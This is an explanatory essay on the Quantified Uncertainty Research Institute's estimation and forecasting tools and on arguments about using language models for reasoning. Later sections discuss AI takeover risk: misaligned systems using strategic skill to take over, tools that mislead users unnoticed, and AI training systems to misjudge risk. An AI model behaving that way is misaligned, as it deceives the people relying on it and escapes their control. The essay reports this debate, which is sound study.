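# The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and AI for epistemics: reasoning tools as public goods

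## Estimation and forecasting tools built for shared use, 2016–2024

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) is a small American nonprofit that built free software for estimating uncertain quantities and forecasting events. Ozzie Gooen, a software engineer, founded it in 2019 and left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute the following year to run it full-time. He never had more than a few colleagues, mainly Nuño Sempere on research and, from 2022, Slava Matyuhin on engineering. In its *About*, QURI describes its purpose as "advancing forecasting and epistemics". Epistemics means the methods people and institutions use to form beliefs, and how reliably those methods lead to true ones.

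Gooen built tools mainly for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and rationalists, who gather around the website LessWrong and study how to reason well. The two communities overlap, and members of both like to settle arguments with estimates, such as how many lives a grant would save or how likely a technology is to arrive by 2040. The inputs to these estimates are often guesses, and Gooen (2015) complained in *Guesstimate* that people rarely calculate how uncertain the output is.

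His answer was epistemic infrastructure, meaning shared tools, data and services that many people rely on to reason, estimate and forecast. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily exclude people from it. Sempere and Gooen (2021) wrote in *Introducing Metaforecast* that "Forecasting is a public good", referring to forecasts. Software fits the definition less neatly because its owner can require a password and payment, as Gooen did for a while with part of his first tool. QURI's programs came close to being public goods because QURI chose to publish the code and let anyone use the websites for free.

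### Guesstimate

Guesstimate, the first of these tools, is a web spreadsheet whose cells can hold probability distributions, which describe how likely each possible value of an uncertain quantity is, instead of single numbers. Gooen announced a public test version on 30 December 2015, about four months after quitting his job to build it. Excel plug-ins could already do the same arithmetic, but they were expensive, hard to learn and awkward to share. In Guesstimate, the user only has to type a low number and a high number. The program treats them as a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the low number and a 5% chance that it is above the high number.

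Guesstimate uses Monte Carlo simulation to compute with such cells. If one cell multiplies two others, the program draws a random value from each of their distributions, multiplies the two values and records the answer. It repeats this with fresh draws, 5,000 times in all, as Boing Boing's *Guesstimate* (2015) described. The average of the answers estimates the mean. When the answers are sorted, the middle one is the median, and the 250th and 4,750th mark off the central 90%. The procedure works for almost any formula, so a user can chain dozens of cells together without knowing the statistics behind them.

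People who do this by hand tend either to treat every unknown as if it were exactly its average, or to multiply all the worst cases together and then all the best cases. FlowingData's *an uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) called both shortcuts "quite incorrect", and the example below shows how far off the second can be.

Simulation does not correct overconfident inputs. Gooen used Guesstimate to rebuild an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of how much influence a British politician has. One early reader found the final range too narrow to believe and suspected that some inputs were single numbers that should have been ranges. Gooen agreed that the range looked narrow, and added that if the model did understate the uncertainty, the spreadsheet had already revealed something that was hard to see in the original article.

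The same reader also worried about the shape of the distributions, since the first version offered few. In April 2016 Gooen added the lognormal. According to Guesstimate's *4/5/2016 Updates* (2016), it suits quantities that cannot be negative and have a long tail of high values. Money, populations and durations often have this shape.

### Squiggle

A spreadsheet becomes hard to follow as it grows. Squiggle, which QURI released in an early form in 2022, is a programming language for the same job, and someone who can use Guesstimate can already write simple Squiggle. Suppose a course will attract 10 to 100 people and save each of them 2 to 8 hours of work. The total saving takes three lines:

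```
people = 10 to 100
hoursEach = 2 to 8
people * hoursEach
```

Squiggle's documentation defines "to" as a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval between the two numbers. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is therefore the geometric mean of the two endpoints (the square root of their product). Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty* notes that this is below the midpoint. For attendance, the median is √(10 × 100), or about 32, well below the midpoint of 55. For hours, it is √(2 × 8), or 4.

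If the two quantities are independent, the exact answer needs no simulation, because multiplying lognormals means adding bell curves. The median of the product is 31.6 × 4, or about 126 hours. The spread takes one more step. On a bell curve the central 90% reaches 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, so the standard deviations of the two logarithms are

σ₁ = ln(100/10) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.70

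σ₂ = ln(8/2) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.42

Independent spreads combine by adding their squares and taking the square root, so σ = √(0.70² + 0.42²) ≈ 0.82. The 90% interval runs from 126 / e^(1.645 × 0.82) to 126 × e^(1.645 × 0.82), or roughly 33 to 485 hours.

Multiplying the endpoints would have given 20 to 800, which is too wide because it assumes that both quantities hit their extremes together. Attendance has a 5% chance of exceeding 100 and hours have a 5% chance of exceeding 8, so if the two are independent, the chance that both happen is 5% of 5%, or one in 400. A low turnout will often coincide with a large saving per head, and the two partly cancel. The range of 20 to 800 therefore covers nearly 98% of the outcomes. It would be the correct 90% interval only if the two quantities always rose and fell together, and a modeller who assumes independence without thinking about it can produce an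 interval that is too narrow.

The mean is 126 × e^(σ²/2), or about 177 hours, some 40% above the median. It is higher because a few outcomes exceed the median by several hundred hours, while none can fall more than 126 hours below it, since the total cannot be negative. About two-thirds of the outcomes fall below the mean, so a donor who funds many such courses should expect an average of about 177 hours per course, with most courses falling short of that.

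All of this a Guesstimate user could have done in three cells. Squiggle's main addition is the function, a formula with an input left open. Adapting QURI's own launch example, the population of New York t years after 2022 might be

```
population(t) = (8.1M to 8.4M) * (0.99 to 1.05) ^ t
```

This one line holds an estimate for every year, with a range that widens as t grows. Another model can use the function as a part. Squiggle also has mixtures, for cases where the modeller believes in two different stories. The reference manual for Squiggle describes a function that takes a list of distributions and a list of weights, so that

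```
mixture([10 to 100, 500 to 2000], [0.9, 0.1])
```

gives a 90% chance of an ordinary course and a 10% chance that it spreads widely. And because a Squiggle model is plain text, its author can keep old versions, and colleagues can propose changes line by line, as programmers do.

It was debatable from the start whether this justified a new language. Statisticians already had Stan and PyMC, which infer unknown quantities from data, whereas Squiggle can only calculate the consequences of stated beliefs. Gooen replied that those languages are for large datasets, while Squiggle, which starts in under a tenth of a second and runs inside a web page, is for quick personal estimates that outsiders can read and audit. Public models built in commercial risk-analysis packages would have been useless to anyone without a licence.

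Squiggle's advantage was harder to establish against Python. *What is estimational programming*, an essay comparing Squiggle with other languages, argued that a general-purpose language forces users to write out "Monte Carlo longhand". A critic on LessWrong replied that the main example, turning two percentiles into a lognormal in a few characters, was a special case. A Python user made the related point that Python also needs only one line once one knows how to convert the percentiles. Both objections have some merit, and later events partly support them. Squigglepy, a package from the research group Rethink Priorities, brought Squiggle's style of notation into Python, so some people evidently wanted the notation without the language.

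QURI built Squiggle Hub, a website where people write, run and publish Squiggle models. Gooen and Matyuhin hoped authors would build on one another's models. In one case they imagined, a researcher publishes her estimates of the value of work on AI safety and on biosecurity, a donor's model draws on them, and the donor's figures update whenever hers change. The first release did not support this because models could not yet import one another, so users had to copy code by hand. All models were public at first, and private models came later.

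### Foretold and Metaforecast

Estimates of this kind are hard to check because nobody will ever count, for example, the hours a course saved. QURI's second line of work was on forecasts, which can be checked against what happens. It focused on judgmental forecasting, in which people or machines use judgment to assign probabilities to future events when data alone do not determine those probabilities.

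Foretold was a website for recording such forecasts. Most forecasting sites of the time asked yes-or-no questions or allowed only simple distributions. Foretold let forecasters enter a distribution of any shape for a number such as next year's sales, using an input editor that Gooen had adapted from Guesstimate (Gooen 2019, *Introducing Foretold.io*). Groups could keep their questions private. Gooen thought the lack of this feature had been a bottleneck, since several effective altruist organisations were running internal forecasts in Google Docs. Bots could also submit forecasts and earn scores. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, gave the project $90,000, and Gooen had spent about $25,000 of it by the time of the announcement.

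Metaforecast, which Sempere led, is a search engine for forecasting sites, which by 2021 were too numerous for anyone to follow. In March 2021 it collected forecasts daily from more than ten platforms, covering about 2,100 open questions, over half of them from the forecasting site Metaculus. Sempere and Gooen considered forecasting fragmented because platforms word similar questions differently and report the answers as odds, probabilities or distributions. The developers later connected the search engine to the outside services listed on its *About* page, including Twitter, and opened its data to other programmers.

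Metaforecast showed forecasts side by side and rated each from one to five stars to indicate how much to trust it. In Sempere's version, a Metaculus question got two stars if it had fewer than 100 forecasts and four if it had more than 300. A question from Good Judgment's panel of proven "superforecasters" also got four, and a public Guesstimate model got one. The ratings were based on the opinions of people who knew the platforms, not on how often each platform had been right. Sempere and Gooen acknowledged this and wanted to replace opinion with track records as they accumulated.

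### Relative values and scorable functions

Two further ideas extend the Squiggle function, the first to comparisons of value. Treating estimates as independent did no harm in the course example, but it badly distorts these comparisons. Suppose an analyst measures everything in minutes of healthy life and, unsure how money converts into health, values $1 at 0.001 to 100 minutes. Then $5 is worth 0.005 to 500 minutes. If the two ranges are treated as independent, $1 appears to have more than a one-in-three chance of being worth more than $5. Converting both amounts to a common unit loses the information that $5 is always worth more than $1.

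Gooen's remedy was the relative value function, a program that takes the names of two items and returns a distribution for how many times more valuable the first is than the second. His example has four items: $1, $5, a 0.001% chance of death and a 0.005% chance of death. He estimates that $5 is worth 4.7 to 5 times as much as $1 (slightly less than five, since each extra dollar matters a little less), that the smaller risk is as bad as losing $10 to $10,000, and that the larger risk is 4.7 to 5 times as bad as the smaller. The program works out all six comparisons from these three estimates. The results are precise when comparing the two sums of money or the two risks, and vague only when comparing money with a risk of death, which is where he is most uncertain.

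The format also lets people share the parts of a value function they agree on. Two people who disagree about whether climate work beats work on nuclear risk may still agree on how climate projects rank against one another, and can share that part of the function. Others can combine functions from different fields wherever some items overlap. However, authors must be able to program, and every item needs a clear alternative to measure it against. For example, a presidential candidate can be valued only relative to another candidate.

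*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* describes a small trial of how well people judge such ratios. Six effective altruist researchers made pairwise comparisons of 15 pieces of research, which ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Their ratings were so inconsistent that the experimenter wanted better ways to elicit and combine them before building any forecasting system on them. A relative value function would remove some of the inconsistency, because it computes every ratio from the same few estimates, so its ratios are always consistent with one another. It would not make those estimates any better. Six people are also too few to show how bad the problem is in general.

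The second idea carries the function into forecasting. A scorable function is a forecast written as a program that returns a prediction for each of many inputs and that others can score on any of them later. Gooen (2024), in *Scorable Functions*, starts from a question of the form "Will event X happen in 2024?" If the weeks pass and nothing happens, the probability should fall, say from 90% on 1 January to 10% on 31 December. A forecaster could edit the number every week or set up a bot to do it. Or she could submit the rule itself:

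```
probability(day) = 0.9 - 0.8 * day / 365
```

This line represents 366 daily forecasts, and readers can see in January what she expects to think in August. The forecasts can be scored mechanically with a common measure called the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The function gives 0.74 on day 73 and 0.42 on day 219. If the event never happens, those two forecasts score 0.55 and 0.18.

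Gooen cared about larger examples, such as a function that predicts American inflation in any month through 2026 from the unemployment rate and the central bank's interest rate, or one that predicts life expectancy for any country and year to 2100. Narrow versions already existed. The data-science site Kaggle runs contestants' models on hidden data, and the hedge fund Numerai scores submitted models on live markets, but neither takes general questions about the future.

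A commenter objected that most forecasters do not think in functions. His view of life expectancy, for example, might be a steady trend plus a three-year jump in rich countries when someone cures cancer around 2030, and a smaller jump in poor countries two years later. He wrote that this sentence surely described his view better than code would. Gooen answered that the sentence was too imprecise to score, and that a plain linear or exponential trend with honest uncertainty would capture perhaps 90% of the benefit. He also thought people were judging functions by the wrong standard, since someone who answers a hundred questions in three times the time it takes to answer one should expect each answer to be rougher. This seems right, but it implies that functions would suit broad coverage better than a single hard question on which a decision depends. Gooen later became less enthusiastic about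 the idea because he came to expect that people would ask a language model for a forecast when they needed one.

### A nonprofit, and its users

Guesstimate began as a company. It started selling paid plans for private models in April 2016, and Guesstimate's *6/21/2016 Updates* (2016) announced accounts for whole organisations, with a 14-day trial for private work. Gooen came to think the business would struggle. He concluded that the market for numerical tools was a niche and that the products likely to sell were specialised. A version for property investors, for example, would earn far more than Guesstimate but be of little use to anyone choosing between charities. Causal, a similar venture-funded product, turned toward financial modelling before another company bought it.

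He gave two other reasons for not turning Squiggle into a business. He was unsure what would sell, especially as language models improved and changed what people wanted from decision tools. His main aim was to help effective altruist and rationalist researchers, whose needs differ from those of firms with money to spend. He also admitted that he found it more motivating to win over nonprofits than corporate customers.

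When Gooen was still at Oxford, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, suggested that he instead build a company around a product that would sell, while spending part of his time on research. The commenter cited Bellroy, a wallet maker whose success had helped support LessWrong. Gooen replied that he was planning over 10 to 30 years and that a business might take up 6 to 20 of them. His decision not to start a business made QURI dependent on donors. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it more than $650,000 and the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had given $200,000. In 2023 QURI absorbed Guesstimate.

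How much people used the tools that donors funded is only partly known. Metaforecast indexed 17,000 public Guesstimate models in 2021. Guesstimate also reached some people outside its intended audience: *A new data journalism tool* (2016), on the Online Journalism Blog, recommended it to reporters who take the certainty of spreadsheets for granted. Late in 2024, Gooen said that Guesstimate was still much more popular than Squiggle, though its use was declining slightly each year. He could not say how many people used Squiggle, because much of the modelling happened on a public page where QURI could not measure activity well.

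The largest Squiggle project Gooen could name was a model of the cost-effectiveness of the FTX Future Fund's grants. Leopold Aschenbrenner did much of the work on it, and the project ended when FTX collapsed. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund had also used the language, mostly in private, although the Centre published a few models, including one of the cost to an organisation of losing an employee. An outside reviewer remarked that Squiggle did not seem to have many users after four years. Gooen said it had been in serious development for closer to two years, but agreed that it had fewer users than he would have liked.

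He wrote that the work was a minor success of uncertain cost-effectiveness as an ordinary web application. He preferred to judge it as research, in which fewer than two full-time people had produced a working language in under two years. That is a fair defence of the engineering, but his experience of teaching probably better explains why so few people used the language. After several workshops, he thought that effective altruist organisations would need far more training before they wrote many more models, and that AI systems would probably come to write much of the Squiggle code, perhaps with help from a few specialists. By then QURI had built a first tool of that kind, Squiggle AI.

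## The argument for automating reasoning with language models, 2024–2026

In June 2024 Gooen published a long list of claims about what large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do for forecasting and for reasoning in general. After nearly a decade of making tools to help people reason, he thought the models could do most of the reasoning themselves, and that systems built on them were a promising use of charitable money. People now call this work AI for epistemics, which means making AI systems better at finding the truth and getting people to use them for that purpose.

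Gooen uses "epistemic process" to mean any set of procedures for analysing an uncertain topic, from a journalist working alone to a repeatable system of many people and programs. In an LLM-based epistemic process, or LEP, language models do most or all of the work. Suppose a charity wants to know whether to expand into a new country. An LEP might write forecasting questions about costs and local politics, collect government data, email a local doctor offering to pay for her opinion, build a numerical model in Squiggle, and present the results on a page written for the charity's director. A year later, it could look up what happened and score the forecasts.

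Gooen began by claiming that language models can do all or almost all of these steps. He added that he did not mean they could do them cheaply or well, so the claim only rules out the idea that some step needs a human in principle. He expected models to do perhaps a tenth of the work at first, and gradually more.

His next claim was that researchers can study such a process far more easily than they can study people. A human forecaster remembers the last experiment and may refuse to take part in another, whereas a fixed version of a model should return the same output whenever it gets the same input and random seed. A researcher can therefore change one instruction, run the model 500 times with the change and 500 times without it, and compare the results. Human forecasting tournaments are much less controlled, since each draws different participants and organisers rarely record how many hours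 they spent.

Gooen acknowledged that this advantage has limits. Researchers cannot fairly test a model on events from before its release, because its training text may contain the answers. Models also become outdated. He expected GPT-4 to be decent in 2024 at forecasting America's 2025 GDP, but worse in 2030 at forecasting the 2031 figure, even with web search both times.

### Scaffolding, and who will build it

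Ambitious LEPs would need a lot of scaffolding, the software around a language model (prompts, databases, search, code execution) that adapts it to a task. Scaffolding removes much of the advantage just described. A system that searches the live web and adds to its own database can give a different answer every day, and two teams' systems may have little in common in their internal design. Scaffolding also favours large operators. Users may use only one or two complex web services, and Gooen did not expect anyone to build great scaffolding to win a prize of less than $50,000.

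He therefore wanted portable LEPs, small packages that anyone could run and that would never change. The makers of a new forecasting system could report how far it beat the package on the same questions on the same day, which would account for how hard the questions were. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could open at the package's estimate instead of at 50%.

A package could also settle questions that are otherwise too vague for a market. "Will people generally consider project X a failure in 2026?" has no clear answer, so a market could instead use "Will this LEP call it a failure, on average over 20 runs?", which has one. Bettors could test the package on invented news in advance to see how its output changes. But they would then be forecasting that output, so the market would be only as informative as the package's assessment of the project.

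Gooen thought the most likely way for nonprofit projects in this area to fail was to have no effect. AI companies might build planning and other functions into their models, and startups would take the obvious commercial openings. The *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, contains a reply to this worry. Coefficient Giving expected companies to eliminate blatant errors, such as invented court cases, because they have a commercial reason to, but it expected subtler errors and biases to survive because they do not hurt sales. Its best example is sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them, which often makes users more satisfied.

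The reply works for sycophancy but much less well for forecasting, the area where Coefficient Giving said it had more confidence. Forecasting accuracy is easy to measure and valuable to investors, so companies have good reason to pursue it without a donor's help.

### Whether better forecasts would change decisions

Gooen argued that people would make few foreseeable mistakes if they could forecast much better. A voter could learn that a candidate was predictably terrible, and a lonely person could learn that a relationship with a particular chatbot would probably end badly. He also expected better-informed organisations to coordinate better and fight fewer wars. His evidence was the long historical decline in violence, but this is weak support because violence could have fallen for many other reasons. He acknowledged that the risk of conflict between the largest powers might have grown.

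He thought machine forecasts would spread further than human ones because other software could request them on demand, for example to estimate a project's budget or handle an unusual insurance claim. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found this plausible for routine processes like insurance but saw a big leap from there to complex decisions. In the commenter's hypothetical example, American officials have failed for two decades to get a foreign government to sign an agreement, and a forecast puts the chance of success within a year at 10%. A new ambassador then meets every member of the country's parliament and tells them the United States would owe them for publicly supporting the deal, and a year later the government signs. The forecast may have been sound, but it didn't help anyone find the ambassador's plan.

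Gooen replied that forecasts can take a decision as an input, as his scorable functions do, and so give the chance of success under each option. Language models could suggest options too. The commenter proposed a test in which forecasters would judge options from both models and people to see whose were better. Gooen granted that some kinds of human invention would be hard to beat for a while, but said that a lot of more generic strategic work, such as some hedge-fund research, could be automated.

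This left out the commenter's other doubt, whether anyone would use the forecasts. Eight months later Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, conceded much of the point. He wrote that decision-makers often ignore relevant forecasts, and that their bad choices often come from conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness, with someone already recommending the right course. He guessed that a 20% improvement in an organisation's broad strategy might raise profits by only 0.5%. Gooen was arguing that AI strategists would not transform the world overnight, but the same reasoning weakens his earlier claim that better forecasting would prevent most foreseeable mistakes.

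Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on AI strategy, was more hopeful about uptake in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He guessed that human forecasting had stayed niche because its methods, though useful, did not let outsiders beat experienced professionals, and because professions change their habits slowly. He added that AI developers already score their systems numerically, and that people will have strong reasons to switch to AI once it has enough other advantages over human experts. This seems right for firms that lose money when they are wrong, but a minister who dislikes the answer may have less reason to switch.

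### AI intellectuals

Gooen's 2025 essay describes "AI intellectuals", software systems that do the work of a good strategist, policy researcher or commentator. Such a system might work out which public companies should fire their chief executives, or which systems of government do most for economic growth. Gooen thought existing technology was enough to build them, partly because he did not think the human competition was very strong. The writers his community trusts most rely on public information and careful analysis. Most executives, he wrote, spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy and probably did not get their jobs by being brilliant at it.

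He expected adoption to resemble that of self-driving cars, which began with driver assistance and gained autonomy in stages. Early systems would check facts and suggest ideas, and users would gradually learn when to trust them. Even if AI capable of transforming the economy were five years away, he guessed that building good AI intellectuals and winning institutions' trust would take about three of those years.

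A commenter named Sanjay was open to the idea that AI could answer such questions well, but asked how anyone would test it, since without tests people might never trust the answers enough to use them. Gooen's essay suggests several partial tests: have the system predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberation, play strategy games such as Civilization, forecast events, and check its arguments for contradictions. In reply to Sanjay, Gooen also listed standards he expected decent systems to meet, including forecasting roughly as well as Metaculus users who spend ten hours on each question.

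None of these tests fully measures strategic judgment. Testing whether a model can predict experts' views rewards agreement with them even when they are wrong, politics has no score like a game's, and a false view of the world can be consistent. Gooen argued more convincingly that people should be equally suspicious of human intellectuals, most of whom would refuse to be tested. That is a good reason to hold both to the same standard, but it does not show that language models meet it.

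The testing problem also affects his argument about safety. Gooen distinguished AI systems about twice as effective as top human intellectuals from systems a hundred times as effective. He thought the 2x systems could be safer to take advice from than the people we now defer to, and that the 100x systems might be dangerous, especially if they arrived quickly. His plan was to build a 2x system and ask it what to do next. But intellectual ability has no agreed unit, and if strategic judgment is hard to measure, developers may not know when they have built a system well beyond 2x.

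Others thought strategy was the wrong skill to improve. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, the LessWrong writer benwr treated "strategically superhuman" AI, meaning AI better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world, as the milestone to worry about. He especially feared attempts to build "CEO-bots, general-bots, and president-bots". A reader of Gooen's essay worried that strategic ability might be the last thing an AI needed to take over, and suggested more passive systems that would judge what is known.

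Gooen thought this picture was too simple. He expected strategic skill to improve piecemeal and to help only modestly, so that an AI firm with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective per year. He also said that AI intellectuals could be slow and expensive and needed little power to act, so developers could restrict them to giving advice. The percentages are guesses, and the restriction may not last. In his 2024 list, Gooen imagined a trusted LEP that would order vitamin D supplements for a user instead of showing them the research. Even an AI restricted to giving advice would gain much of the power the restriction was meant to withhold if users followed its advice without reading the reasons.

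### Understanding, building and acceleration

Finnveden separated two tasks that Gooen had mostly treated together. One is to raise AI systems' epistemic capabilities relative to their other capabilities. The other is to make sure people hear what AI discovers and trust it to the right degree, for example through independent reports on how truthful popular systems are. Finnveden wrote mostly about the first task but did not consider it more important than the second.

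His case rested on what he called "unforced errors". Hardly anyone powerful wants AI to take over, but he thought many underestimate the chance that it will. If he knew that people would come to have well-calibrated beliefs about this risk, his probability of a takeover would fall by more than half. He also thought early work could have lasting effects. People with poor methods of reasoning cannot easily tell which new methods are better. They may also be more willing to adopt a method before they learn that it contradicts their views.

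The word "relative" matters because of the objection that better epistemics would speed up AI development, since a company could use a good forecasting system to choose its next experiment. Finnveden responded by favouring "understanding" (forecasting, policy, philosophy) over "building" (coding, AI research, biotechnology). He argued that the two need somewhat different methods, because building usually offers quick feedback and precise models, whereas understanding draws on messy evidence from many fields and has to correct for political bias. He was not confident that shifting the balance would reduce risk. The division is also blurry, since deciding which line of AI research to pursue involves both.

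Gooen replied in 2024 that harm would require AI companies to become much better at building AI without becoming much wiser about its dangers, while the groups that could restrain them also failed to benefit. He also proposed what he called a self-enforcing loop, in which people who develop epistemic tools use them to estimate whether further development is good, and stop if the answer is no. But nobody can yet check the tools' answers to long-range questions about the whole of society, such as this one. The loop also depends on developers acting on an unwelcome answer, and it does not stop a competitor from continuing with published code.

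Coefficient Giving judged that its funding was more likely to do good than harm, because the sums were modest and the work concerned downstream tasks instead of fundamental improvements to models. It also defined the scope to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities. But small sums also limit the benefit, unless the work has an unusually large effect on how well people reason. Coefficient Giving said its funding might accelerate AI by producing useful training data and encouraging competition on benchmarks. Yet its list of desired projects includes generating questions to train AI forecasters, and it hoped evaluations would start a "race to the top" among developers.

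Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, stated the problem more generally in 2026. Current models need far more data than people do, so they excel where data or feedback is plentiful, as in mathematics and coding, and lag in philosophy and long-range strategy. Fixing this by making them learn from as little data as people do would probably make them more capable at everything. The writer Ben Goldhaber replied that developers could instead pay for data on good judgment or rely on extensive scaffolding. Both are possible, but Dai's question remains open and is harder to answer than the worry about one grantmaker's budget.

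### Cheap tools and scarce trust

Finnveden also warned against work that would soon be obsolete. He cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. He advised against building anything that others had strong incentives to build better. He liked, for example, the idea of having models write forecasting questions, answer them and later check the results, because the output of such a project grows with computing power.

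By 2026 Forethought, Gooen's publisher, had taken this line of thought further in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which starts from the fact that AI does a growing share of research and software development. The main limit on epistemic tools had been the quality of the models in 2024, but by 2026 it was increasingly a lack of effort to build the tools. Forethought expects this limit to fade too, because anyone with enough computing power will be able to have AI build strong tools quickly. If so, Gooen's worry about expensive scaffolding will matter less, and the hard parts will be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools track the truth.

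The difficulty varies by task. Forecasters can show a record of accuracy, but a tool that clarifies concepts can't. People are bad at telling whether an explanation has improved their understanding or only satisfied them, so training such a tool on their approval could reward persuasiveness. Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for the danger that powerful tools will lead their users away from the truth without anyone noticing. It proposes collecting examples of good human judgment now and making tools open to audit, but admits that it has no clear picture of a solution.

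Forethought's other main worry is that people will come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust, and that the tool will then keep recommending itself. It still favours early adoption in some areas, because it expects some tool to get the first-mover advantage anyway.

*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), which Gooen labelled speculative fiction, is set in 2028 and assumes that developers have broadly succeeded in making AI do what people intend. Trump supporters consult a reasoning system called DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and many people in the middle use DR-INTELLECT. The most accurate system, DR-BAYSIAN, is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and its users are mostly hedge funds and a few technical academics.

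People give their systems money to bet against one another. DR-BAYSIAN wins at first, but its lead shrinks as all the systems come to agree on precise facts about the near future, where being wrong has serious consequences. On everything else, the losing systems develop worldviews in which the bets are invalid or unimportant, or which no evidence could easily test. The systems then compete for uncommitted people, who are easier to convert than believers. Eventually most people with significant resources are permanently committed to one system, and they let it decide what to do with the far greater wealth that advanced AI brings.

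The sketch identifies a weakness in the hope that a good track record will earn trust, though as fiction it is not evidence that any of this will happen. Some people may not be persuaded, because a record persuades only those who accept the test. Political and religious groups have long explained away failed predictions without the help of software. Academic researchers have also taken up the broader concern. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) warns that advances in AI threaten humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

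### Advisers against an intelligence explosion

The most ambitious hope for AI epistemics concerns AI development itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) summarises the standard account of AI catastrophe, in which an AI that can improve itself does so because greater capability helps with almost any goal, and each improved version repeats the process until nobody can control the result. Salib disputes that AI would want to improve itself. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, supposes that people turn to AI advisers they trust, that the advisers deserve this trust because they reason well, and that there is enough common ground for people and systems to trust one another's reasoning. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion really is dangerous, the advisers would then say so, and humanity could coordinate to avoid it.

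Dai (2026) applied a similar idea to strategy in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, suggesting that sufficiently competent AI systems might realise that self-improvement was too dangerous and help people arrange a global pause. He preferred this to having AI systems refuse the work on their own, since companies could probably train the refusals away. He also warned that if the systems were misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend), better strategy would help them take over. One commenter objected that many people already think it unwise to build superintelligence now but lack the ability to coordinate the world, and feared that companies would train their systems not to assess the risk accurately.

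Goldhaber's requirement of common ground is meant to solve the coordination problem, and it is the assumption that Gooen's 2028 scenario most directly contradicts. Goldhaber himself recognised that if different groups listen to different advisers, some will hold back while others race ahead. He expected strategic competence to improve along with models in general, but thought that the auditing and institutions needed for shared trust would take deliberate work.

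## The language-model tools QURI built and how well they work, 2025–2026

The tools QURI released in 2025 and 2026 were much more modest than the trusted advisers Gooen and Goldhaber had imagined. Squiggle AI writes numerical models, RoastMyPost marks possible errors in essays, and Longterm Wiki is an encyclopedia of AI safety. Most of the evidence on how well they work comes from Gooen and readers who tried them. The more careful tests come from other groups working on similar systems.

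### Squiggle AI

A user of Squiggle AI asks in plain language for an estimate, such as the cost-effectiveness of a vaccination campaign, and gets back a Squiggle model of 100 to 200 lines. Gooen wrote in *Introducing Squiggle AI* (2025) that even highly skilled experts struggled with the programming in QURI's earlier tools and often made errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic language model behind the tool, had limited knowledge of Squiggle, so QURI gave it about 20,000 tokens of documentation (a token is a word or part of one).

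Claude drafts the code, including some tests, and ordinary software runs it. If the code fails, Claude gets the error message and revises the code until it runs. Claude then reviews the results and changes the model if a test fails or a number looks suspicious. After that, it tidies the labels and documentation. The user decides how often to repeat these last two steps. QURI also wrote pattern-matching checks for mistakes that language models often make in Squiggle. A full run took between 20 seconds and three minutes and cost QURI $0.10 to $0.35.

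These checks are much better at catching broken code than bad guesses. Squiggle AI does not search the web, so its inputs come from the user or from Claude's training. Claude also writes both the model and its tests. Gooen told users not to trust the default distributions, which were "often highly overconfident", and warned that models often left out important considerations. Identical requests could produce very different results, so he advised running each one two to four times. One of his published examples valued the social benefits of smoking to a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year. He called this estimate clearly overconfident, but included it to show that the tool would estimate things Claude usually refused to discuss.

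Gooen, the main user, said the tool cut the time he needed to build a model from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes. The roughly 20 people who attended QURI's three workshops strongly preferred the tool to writing code by hand. By the release, 30 people outside QURI had run it 168 times. This suggests the tool saved effort, but nobody had measured whether the models it produced were any good. QURI had not formally evaluated it, partly because of the expense and partly because cost-effectiveness estimates rarely have a known right answer.

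A commenter also revived the old dispute about whether Squiggle needed to exist. They thought PyMC notebooks could be just as interactive and handle larger models. Gooen replied that Squiggle AI was fairly independent of the Squiggle language and could produce Python if users wanted it.

### RoastMyPost

RoastMyPost, which QURI released in December 2025, checks blog posts and research documents. The user pastes in a text or a link, chooses evaluators, and gets comments beside the text one to five minutes later. In *Announcing RoastMyPost* (2025), Gooen recommended it for documents of 200 to about 10,000 words. It was free within usage limits. The main checks divide the work between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other software as follows.

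| Check | What the language model does | What other software does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Judges each claim | Perplexity, an AI search service, looks for evidence | Short searches and little context |
| Fallacies | Compares passages with a list of error types | Nothing | Too critical, and no web search |
| Forecasts | Turns the author's prediction into a question and estimates its probability | Perplexity looks for evidence | Handles only yes-or-no forecasts with a percentage |
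| Mathematics | Takes over when the software cannot check a sum | A calculation library recomputes the answer | Mostly limited to simple arithmetic |
| Links | Nothing | Requests each page | Confirms only that the page exists |

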